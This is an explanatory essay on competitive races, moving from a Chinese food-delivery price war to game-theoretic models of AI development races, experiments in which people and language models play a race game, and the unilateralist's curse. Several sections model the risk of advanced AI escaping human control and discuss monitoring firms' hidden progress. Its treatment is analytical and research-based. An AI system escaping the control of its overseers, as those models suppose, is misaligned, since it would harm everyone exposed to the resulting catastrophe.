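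The fight was very expensive, but none of the three companies came close to closing, so it was not a gamble with their existence. *Meituan Swings Back to Profit in Q3* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meituan as a whole lost 18.63 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 and earned 2.07 billion a year later. Smaller platforms may have been in more danger. An industry analyst told Yin (2026), in *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*, that the subsidies had often squeezed them.

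The government also wanted the war to end. Regulators summoned the platforms several times in the first half of 2026 and investigated their subsidies. In June they published draft rules that would ban sales below cost, stop platforms from forcing restaurants to join discounts, and make platforms disclose data on their subsidies (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*). In the first half of the year, officials also approved 52 merger deals in cars, solar power, batteries and similar industries, partly to help firms escape ruinous competition (张, 2026, *整治“内卷式”竞争！市场监管总局上半年开展反垄断合规整改*).

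The draft rules can't have started the recovery, because the loss in Meituan's core business had already shrunk to 2 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. Earlier official pressure may have helped, but the companies' losses already gave them a strong reason to cut back. In the third quarter of 2026, marketing costs were 20 percent lower than a year earlier at Meituan, 26 percent lower at JD and 38 percent lower at Alibaba.

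No company won the market outright. Meituan's core business earned a margin of 7.3 percent in that quarter, compared with about 21 percent in 2024, so the price war seems to have reduced the profits the companies were competing for. The price war could also start again. Ødegaard and Zheng found that three players in a dollar auction can keep the rivalry going in cycles.

### What usually ends a price war

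Famous fights and lawsuits are a poor guide to how often price wars end in ruin, but there is good reason to expect that they rarely ruin every competitor. In the £240 million example, fighting on is worth nothing to either firm on average, while a merger would immediately let them share the whole market, so the owners should want to merge on the first day.

Firms in a price war often don't make a deal at the start, partly because competition law may forbid it and partly because each side wants the larger share. They may not know which of them is stronger until they have fought for a while. Each month of delay costs the two firms £20 million, so they gradually become more willing to make a deal. In Daepp and colleagues' figures on listed companies, mergers and acquisitions were several times as common as bankruptcies and liquidations. That is consistent with losses pushing rivals toward deals,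 but most of those mergers probably had nothing to do with price wars.

If the firms can't merge, one of them may leave the market, as the cinemas did, or investors may stop funding it. The food-delivery companies all stayed in the market but reduced their subsidies, under some pressure from the state. A firm with no other business and little cash is in the most danger, because it may run out of money before any of these things happens.

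A firm in a price war can mostly control its own losses, unlike one in a contest where a rival's failure could destroy everybody. If it raises its prices or closes the business, its losses will shrink or stop even if its rivals carry on. But contracts can commit it to further spending, and managers who started the price war may be unwilling to admit defeat.

Being able to leave a price war doesn't always save the firm. A company that starts the example with £240 million and leaves after six months still has £180 million. It can carry on if it has other businesses, but if the disputed market was its only one, it will probably close, though it can return the money to its shareholders. Fighting on may be that company's only chance of survival.

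## Races toward a technology that could destroy every competitor

A firm may gain much less by leaving a race toward a dangerous technology than by leaving a price war. Leaving a price war stops the firm's losses, even if it then has to close, but a rival that stays in a technology race can still cause a disaster that kills everyone at both firms.

People who say the race for advanced AI can't stop usually argue that if their side doesn't build it, another company or country will, with worse results. This argument assumes that each side does better by continuing to race, whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, disputes the argument. Economists and political scientists have built several models to find out when this assumption holds.

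### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams racing to develop a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

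If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a little more safety makes winning more valuable but less likely. Each team chooses the safety level where these effects balance, which is μ/(ne), or full safety if that figure is above 1. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e (at most 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

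| Race | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 23% |

More rivals and more hostility both raise the risk. The risk is lower when capabilities vary widely, because skill then decides the race more often than corner-cutting does. Information about rivals' capabilities can also raise the risk, which *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising, since one might expect better-informed teams to make better choices. When two bitter rivals learn that they are almost level, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.1 and full hostility, its safety level is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

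Self-preservation restrains teams in this model if they don't much mind who wins. Two teams with hostility of 0.5 or less take every precaution, as long as they don't know each other's capabilities. With full hostility they take risks, because losing the race is then as bad as dying. Treating those outcomes as equally bad contradicts the stake premise for anyone who would much rather lose a race than die in a disaster. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down and see whether the others follow.

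EA Forum's *AI race* notes that the model fits any race in which the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing its precautions.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

It seems obvious that competitors should become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't if the disaster would strike all of them equally. In Tan's model, two players can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise a disaster costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

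- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player faces the same expected loss from a disaster whether leading or following, so that loss doesn't affect which option is better. Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 0.8, the leader wins a prize of 30 if the outcome is safe, the cost of leading is 10, and each player loses 200 in a disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 24 − 40 − 10 = −26, and the follower's is −40.

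| | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −26 | −66 |
| Follower | −40 | −80 |
| Advantage of leading | 14 | 14 |
| Each player if nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the disaster makes both players much worse off but leaves the advantage of leading at 14. Tan calculates that leading beats following whenever the prize is above I/π, or 12.5 here. But deployment is worth more than zero to the leader only if the prize is above 62.5, or 112.5 once the disaster doubles. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

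The bottom row of the table matters most for the self-preservation argument. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, and a player who expected the other to wait would wait too, since 0 is better than −26. The disaster cancels out only because Tan compares leading with following, and a follower's rival has by definition deployed. Tan acknowledges that the rival's acceleration is the default in the model, not a choice anyone can deter.

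A worse disaster makes a player more cautious unless the player is certain that the rival will deploy. Suppose the rival will deploy with probability q if this player waits. Waiting is worth −40q on average and deploying is worth −26, so the player should deploy only if q is above 65 percent. If D doubles to 400, the threshold rises to 82.5 percent, and at 2,000 it is 96.5 percent.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on the assumption that the other side will wait. Under that assumption, Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike gives a government that waits a payoff of zero, and a more destructive war makes the government less willing to attack. The AGI formula gives the same result under the same assumption.

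The comparison also leaves out much of what a player could gain by waiting, even though Tan assumes that more research makes AI safer. Suppose safety research removes 20 percent of the remaining risk each year. Five more years would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 80 to about 93 percent, and deploying would then be worth about 3 to the leader instead of −26. If both players could wait five years, they would have a good reason to do so.

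Tan is skeptical of voluntary pauses and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One method is to require each player to post a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a deposit of 14 would eliminate the advantage of leading. Tan calculates that for the leader to take full account of the harm to both players, its liability would have to be twice the harm to one player. Nobody could post that amount if the disaster were human extinction.

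Another method is to share the prize. If the follower received 30 percent of it, the leader's payoff would be −33.2 and the follower's −32.8, so nobody would want to lead. The agreement would work only if the winner kept its promise after gaining overwhelming power.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would do little to slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimate of D. That follows if each player is sure the other will deploy. Otherwise a warning shot could slow the race by making each player more cautious and leading each to expect more caution from the other. But Tan's model also includes a "saviour premium", an extra reason to hurry for a player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's.

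### How shared danger changes the prisoner's dilemma

A worse disaster can turn a race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if either player presses, this also creates a risk of disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 3 on average.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses |
|---|---|---|
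| Player holds back | 3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Player presses | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

If the rival presses, pressing is better by 1, just as it was without the disaster, because the disaster lowers both of the player's payoffs equally. This is Tan's cancellation. If the rival holds back, pressing was better by 2 without the disaster, but now holding back is better by 1. The disaster doesn't cancel in this case because the player can prevent it by holding back too.

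*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organization RAND, presents a model of this race. According to Tan's summary, the players can reach a stable agreement to develop AGI safely when the potential harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that this describes the period before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way, the rival is already accelerating.

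Whether a race has started matters less than whether competitors can still see and react to each other. A rival that is racing today can choose differently next month, unless it has already deployed the dangerous system or nobody could observe its change of course in time to respond.

### When profit-seeking firms would slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can react in this way. They study when firms that care only about profit would pace AI development without government intervention. The paper followed a public call for such pacing by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

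In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. The firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits only when the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety. The risk usually grows with this lead, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. Pacing means developing at speed g to stay level with safety.

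A firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and falls at rate β when its rival races, where α is larger than β. The results also depend on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make endless racing, starting level with safety, worth as much as it is under the model's changing risk. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives three regions. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

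| Effective hazard | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has the firms pace forever from a tie |
| Between the cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on how advanced each firm and safety are now, not on who did what earlier.

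The lower cut-off is the growth in profit that firms give up by pacing together. Suppose one unit of time in the example is ten years. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 10 percent a year, because its own progress adds 20 percent and its rival's takes away 10. If both develop at half speed, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. Firms that pace therefore give up 5 percentage points of growth a year, while firms that race face the hazard rate. If that rate is below 5 percent a year, a firm does better by racing even if its rival would pace forever.

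If the firms discount the future at 15 percent a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times a firm's current annual profit. With a constant hazard of 4 percent a year, racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.04), or about 11 times, so the firms race. With a hazard of 6 percent, racing is worth only about 9 times annual profit, and both firms would prefer to pace.

The upper cut-off is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses more. Its progress adds only 10 percent a year to its profit, while its racing rival still takes away 10 percent, so its profit growth falls from 10 percent a year to zero. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless will slow down only if the hazard is above 10 percent a year. Even then, slowing down helps only if the firm is in the lead, because otherwise its rival's progress keeps the danger just as high.

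Between the cut-offs, whether a firm races depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead does better to pace until its rival catches up if the rival will then pace too. But if the firm expects its rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The firm therefore races, though both firms would be better off if both paced.

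A firm can be sure of some benefit from restraint only if its rival would respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can use a future race as a threat. Both pace themselves until either one races, and then both race forever. Under their assumptions, this works whenever each firm does at least as well when both pace themselves as when both race. As in a nuclear standoff, each side holds back because the other could make things worse for both.

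These conditions allow restraint without any government, but they are hard to meet. In the model, firms still race at a hazard of 4 percent a year, which leaves only a 45 percent chance of avoiding disaster for 20 years. They accept these odds because they count disaster only as lost profit. If the people who run them also count their own deaths, or anyone else's, they will pace at lower levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh point out that caring about wider losses makes pacing easier to sustain.

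Pacing may also come too late. When capability is far ahead of safety, the leading firm races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take a long time, give up a lot of growth and leave the firms exposed to danger throughout. Faster safety research helps because it shortens the wait and reduces the growth lost to pacing. In the example, if the hazard is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce the lower cut-off from 5 to 2 percent a year and the upper one from 10 to 4 percent. But if the hazard keeps growing with capability's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

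### Hidden progress

Because AI companies have models that outsiders haven't seen, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress for a fixed time before they release it. A firm that breaks a tacit agreement to pace themselves can race in secret for that long. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the rival can't catch up, and the first firm earns higher profits until disaster strikes.

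With the growth and discount rates above and a constant hazard of 6 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing survives only if rivals discover a firm's hidden progress within about two years. If the hazard is 5.2 percent, just above the lower cut-off, the limit is about five months. Above the upper cut-off, pacing survives however long firms can hide their progress, because racing in secret is too dangerous to be worth it.

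Firms can therefore gain by letting others see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from outside organizations such as METR could work inside a company and report on its internal progress.

This conclusion is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In the older model, each team makes a single final choice and uses information only to decide how many precautions to drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so each can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Both effects could occur in a real race. Frequent reports might help firms hold back for years, but a report that a rival is a week from a decisive breakthrough might make them rush. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early stages of a race but make the last stage less stable.

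Tan's model also differs from Fudenberg and Koh's in what competitors stand to win. In Tan's model, the race ends when someone wins, and the loser gets nothing and can't retaliate, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits throughout and can always respond. If advanced AI gives a lasting, decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, threatening to race later does little to deter a rival, and Tan's pessimism is easier to justify. If leads remain small and rivals catch up within months, Fudenberg and Koh's model probably fits better.

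### When a state would gain by pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar question for two states that could build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. Each state either races or pauses to make its technology as safe as possible. A state that pauses may still win, but a racing rival has a better chance. If the winner raced, the paper gives its AI a 15 percent chance of escaping human control, based on surveys of AI researchers.

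A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if control is lost. W is the size of the winner's advantage. Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds", depending on how bad the states think a loss of control would be. The figures below follow from their formulas for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, at the lowest level of technological uncertainty they plot.

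| World | What the states do | Cost of losing control, C |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 |

In the fourth world, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to catch up. This happens only when the lead is clear. If the leading state would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

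The gap between 1.6 and 8.9 is wide because a state gains little by pausing alone. If both states race, the chance of a loss of control is 15 percent. If only one pauses, the other wins 82 percent of the time, so the chance of a loss of control falls only to about 12 percent. If both pause, it is zero. A state therefore needs to fear a loss of control several times as much to pause alone as to join its rival's pause.

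Uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. Doubling this uncertainty lowers the two cut-offs to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing more attractive.

Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful than they used to. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government weighs losing control of AI against losing the race. The model also has each state choose only once, so neither can pause for a few months to test the other's intentions.

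*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to build superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, the paper argues, racing makes war between great powers more likely, because a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack first. Racing would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI and weaken liberal democracy. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), in which states should prefer to cooperate.

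Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that a rival's progress is a poor reason to speed up if winning would probably kill the winner. Her claim is stronger than Katzke and Futerman's, since a state that accepted it would have little reason to race even against a rival that refused to stop. The claim depends on the winner's own AI being very likely to cause a disaster. If the chance were 15 percent, Roussel and colleagues' figure, her argument would not apply to a state that regarded defeat as almost as bad as extinction.

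The models disagree mainly about whether the escape premise holds.

| Work | If one competitor holds back | Escape premise |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway | False |
| Abraham and colleagues | The rival may hold back too, if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first | True if both hold back |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The rival catches up, then may pace | Depends on the hazard and on what firms expect |
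| Roussel and colleagues | The rival races in Preemption and Subversion, pauses in Safe Harmony, and may do either in Trust | Mostly false if the rival races, true if it pauses |
| Katzke and Futerman | The rival can hold back if each side trusts the other | True if both hold back |

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, is the closest to the work of Abraham and colleagues. It adds risks that build up over time to a model of the race, and these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

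A competitor in these models cannot make itself safe just by leaving the race, as Jellicoe could by turning away at Jutland. Because the catastrophe would be shared, restraint protects a competitor only if it leads others to hold back, or at least delays the danger while safety improves. Tan assumes that restraint does neither, so the cancellation result is not evidence that restraint would fail.

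### How people behave in a race game

Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants (338 in the main analysis) who played companies developing AI. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

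The player who went furthest won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

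Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Unsafe play averaged 56 percent at both levels. Each participant also chose one of six gambles as a measure of their attitude to risk, and that choice didn't predict how they played.

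The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests that people do respond to a large change in risk. But the groups also differed in other ways, such as nationality: 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. Nationality didn't predict Unsafe play in the researchers' analysis, but random assignment would have made the comparison more convincing.

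The difference between a maximum risk of 60 percent and one of 90 percent may have mattered so little because both versions of the game gave players a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than their rivals and a good reason to avoid an all-out race. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 103 points in the 60 percent version or 99 in the 90 percent version. If both always play Unsafe, they can expect only about 27 points each in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version.

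The clearest pattern came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after seeing their predictions fail. People were much more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and in one version of the analysis the odds more than doubled. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors react to each other, but it also means that one reckless choice can set off another.

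The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being a step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. The experiment therefore doesn't show that falling behind generally makes people reckless, though it may in some situations.

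The stakes were small, with £2 for taking part, a bonus of up to £5, and a prize worth £2 for winning the race. People might well be more careful if their lives were at stake, or more aggressive if they could win a fortune. The setback affected only the player who had won, while losers kept what they had earned in each round. That makes it a private risk, like a bankruptcy, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one competitor's mistake would destroy everyone.

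### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same game and compared them with the human players. The table shows how often some of the models played Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
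| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Two players with the same average can follow very different rules. People's choices, like Claude Sonnet 5's, depended most on what their opponent had just done. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the maximum risk. Behavior also varied widely from person to person, but stayed within a narrow range for most of the models.

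Instructions could outweigh these differences. When the researchers described the company's executive as willing to take large risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that consulted such a model on strategy could therefore get reckless or cautious advice depending on a few words in the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail for a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about how the race would change after a move and 17 percent about expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but their Unsafe choices alone don't show that they weighed the risk and accepted it. Pham and colleagues treat their results as exploratory and warn against reading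 the choices as a measure of a model's general safety.

They also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that danger increases with the number of teams. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. This is a weak test of the prediction because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

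## Who acts when competitors disagree about the danger

Adding competitors to a race makes it more likely that one of them badly underestimates the danger. If any one of them can cause a shared catastrophe by itself, the least worried one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even if every party is honest, unbiased and concerned only with the common good.

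Suppose a new AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and several developers each estimate this risk independently. The logarithms of their estimates follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of the estimates between 5 and 20 percent and 16 percent below 5 percent. Each developer will go ahead only if its own estimate is below 5 percent, so all of them would stop if they knew the true risk. With N developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N.

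| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Typical lowest estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 29% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 58% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 83% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.8% |

These developers want to survive and would refuse a 10 percent risk, and a typical one estimates the risk correctly. But the knowledge premise has to hold for every developer that could act, and with five developers, it fails for at least one more often than not.

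Something similar happened with rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, but in the mid-nineteenth century there were still almost none in the wild. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also affects agreements that need everyone's consent. If a pause in AI development requires all five developers to join, the one that thinks the danger is lowest has the least reason to agree, and it can prevent the pause by refusing.

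### How well the curse fits AI developers

Estimates of AI risk vary widely. Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

These differences don't look like random errors. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks experts' positions down into their premises. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the risks are overstated, expects many developers to build AI at the same time, so that good systems can be used against rogue ones. He also sees no significant incentive to give AI a drive to dominate. If he is right, the developer that goes ahead is not making a mistake. The curse explains why somebody will probably go ahead if the danger is real, but it isn't evidence of the danger.

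The curse is weaker when developers make the same errors. If all five developers relied on the same evidence and always reached the same estimate, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 16 percent, the same as for one developer.

Selection makes the curse stronger, because people who think a technology is too dangerous may never become able to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that people who understood the threat didn't start AI companies. If only people whose estimates of the danger are below 10 percent become developers, the chance that any given developer's estimate is below 5 percent doubles to 32 percent, and the chance that at least one of five goes ahead rises from 58 to 85 percent.

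A developer that understands the curse can correct for it by being more cautious than its own estimate suggests. In the original example, the group's risk of a mistake would fall back to 16 percent if each of the five went ahead only with an estimate below 2.8 percent. A majority vote would reduce the risk further, to about 3 percent, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake.

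*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a blog post, argues that fully rational parties with a shared goal would correct for excess optimism themselves. A party's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably seen reasons not to, so the party should doubt its own optimism. In the post's example, 15 parties each have a 75 percent chance of judging a project correctly. Even a party that thinks the project is good should act only about 15 percent of the time.

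This reasoning helps less in a race. Developers that each want the prize for themselves don't share a goal. A developer also can't infer that its rivals think the technology is safe just because they are building it, since they may be doing so only because they expect everyone else to.

Acting alone can also do good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues doubt that a general rule against acting alone would have improved history. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. But they add that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures.

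Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the curse does little harm where later safeguards catch mistakes. A researcher who is too optimistic about a malaria drug can safely send it on for testing, because later stages exist to find side effects. The curse matters most where disasters are rare but extreme, the field is poorly regulated, or the technology is new. Armstrong expected all three conditions to apply to future AI.

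### The belief that one's own hands are safer

A developer that fears AI very much may also hurry, if it thinks its rivals are more careless. Tan adds this belief to the model in which two players race to deploy AGI. As before, V is the prize, I is the cost of deploying, and D is what each player loses in a disaster. But now the player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. If the winner takes everything, the player expects:

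- If it deploys first: π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I
- If its rival deploys first: −(1 − π_rival)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of deploying first, π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival). Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. When both players are equally safe, this term is zero, so the size of the disaster does not affect the advantage.

Suppose that in the earlier example, with a prize of 30 and a cost of 10, the player still puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 0.8 but its rival's at only 0.7.

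| | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Player deploys first | −26 | −66 |
| Rival deploys first | −60 | −120 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 34 | 54 |
| Saviour premium (included above) | 20 | 40 |

Doubling the size of the disaster now gives the player a stronger reason to hurry. With D at 200, it would want to deploy first even if the prize were worthless, because it would expect −50 from deploying and −60 from letting its rival deploy. Tan calls this a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the causes differ. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a party acts because it underestimates the danger, whereas the saviour premium is largest for a player that fears the danger most.

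Greater fear leads to more haste only if the rival is likely to deploy anyway. Suppose the rival will deploy with probability q if the player waits. Each extra unit of D then lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.2 if it deploys and by 0.3q if it waits. A worse disaster therefore favors deploying if q is above 0.2/0.3, or about 67 percent, and favors waiting if q is lower. The cut-off is the player's own risk divided by its rival's. If a player thinks its own risk is 28 percent and its rival's is 30, it would have to be more than 93 percent sure that the rival will deploy before a worse disaster favored haste.

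Developers who believe the technology is safer in their hands than in a rival's are sometimes right. Some developers work more carefully than others, and if a rival with a 30 percent risk is certain to deploy, a developer with a 20 percent risk reduces the danger to everyone by deploying first. A leading developer may also be able to raise its rivals' standards, which, according to Tan, is Dario Amodei's argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier.

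But joining a race can make the others hurry. If the safer player joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30 to 25 percent, provided nobody cuts precautions. If the extra competition adds more than 5 percentage points to both players' risks, the safer player should have stayed out.

According to Tan, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI all justify moving fast by claiming to be safer than others. If each means that his company is the safest of the three, at least two of them are wrong. But their claims may be compatible, because Altman's argument, as Tan reports it, compares American AI with AI built by authoritarian states.

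If five developers each sincerely claim to be the safest and nothing else distinguishes them, each has only a one in five chance of being right. A developer should therefore look for evidence that would convince someone with no stake in the company. Its willingness to help rivals is another good test. The saviour premium disappears if the rival becomes equally safe, so a developer racing mainly for safety's sake should be eager to share its safety methods.

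### "It will happen without me"

People can also justify taking part without claiming to be safer than anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the choice might look to an OpenAI researcher who recognizes the danger. If the researcher quits, OpenAI will probably destroy the world anyway, and if OpenAI shut down, Google would do it. Staying brings a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps a share of the winner's power. They also quote Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized it was happening with or without him: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant."

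The argument is often correct for a single employee who thinks only of self-interest. Suppose a company's work has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and one researcher's departure would cut that chance by 0.01 percentage points. If the researcher values their own life at $10 million, the extra safety is worth $1,000 to them, much less than their salary. The escape premise fails because quitting barely reduces their chance of dying, even though death may be the worst outcome they can imagine.

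The argument fails if the researcher also cares about other people. Cutting the risk to 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points prevents 800,000 deaths on average. The argument also fails for a large group of researchers. If a thousand of them could each cut the risk by that much, they could eliminate it by leaving together.

The argument that someone else will do the work anyway is weaker for a company than for an employee. Suppose five companies each run an independent 10 percent risk of destroying everyone. If one company stops, most of the danger remains, but the combined risk falls from 41 percent to 34 percent. The argument holds fully only if somebody else would do the same work just as soon and just as dangerously. A company that joins the race for this reason also makes the argument more convincing to the next one.

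Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument explains only part of what AI developers do. They put more weight on optimism and on people getting used to enormous risks, and they suspect that some leaders who talk about extinction don't quite believe in it. They also doubt AI researchers who say that China will build the technology first if they don't. OpenAI's founders didn't give this reason at the start, and people who thought it would be terrible for either side to build the technology would at least suggest a treaty. The change of reasons suggests that fear of China wasn't the original motive, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded now.

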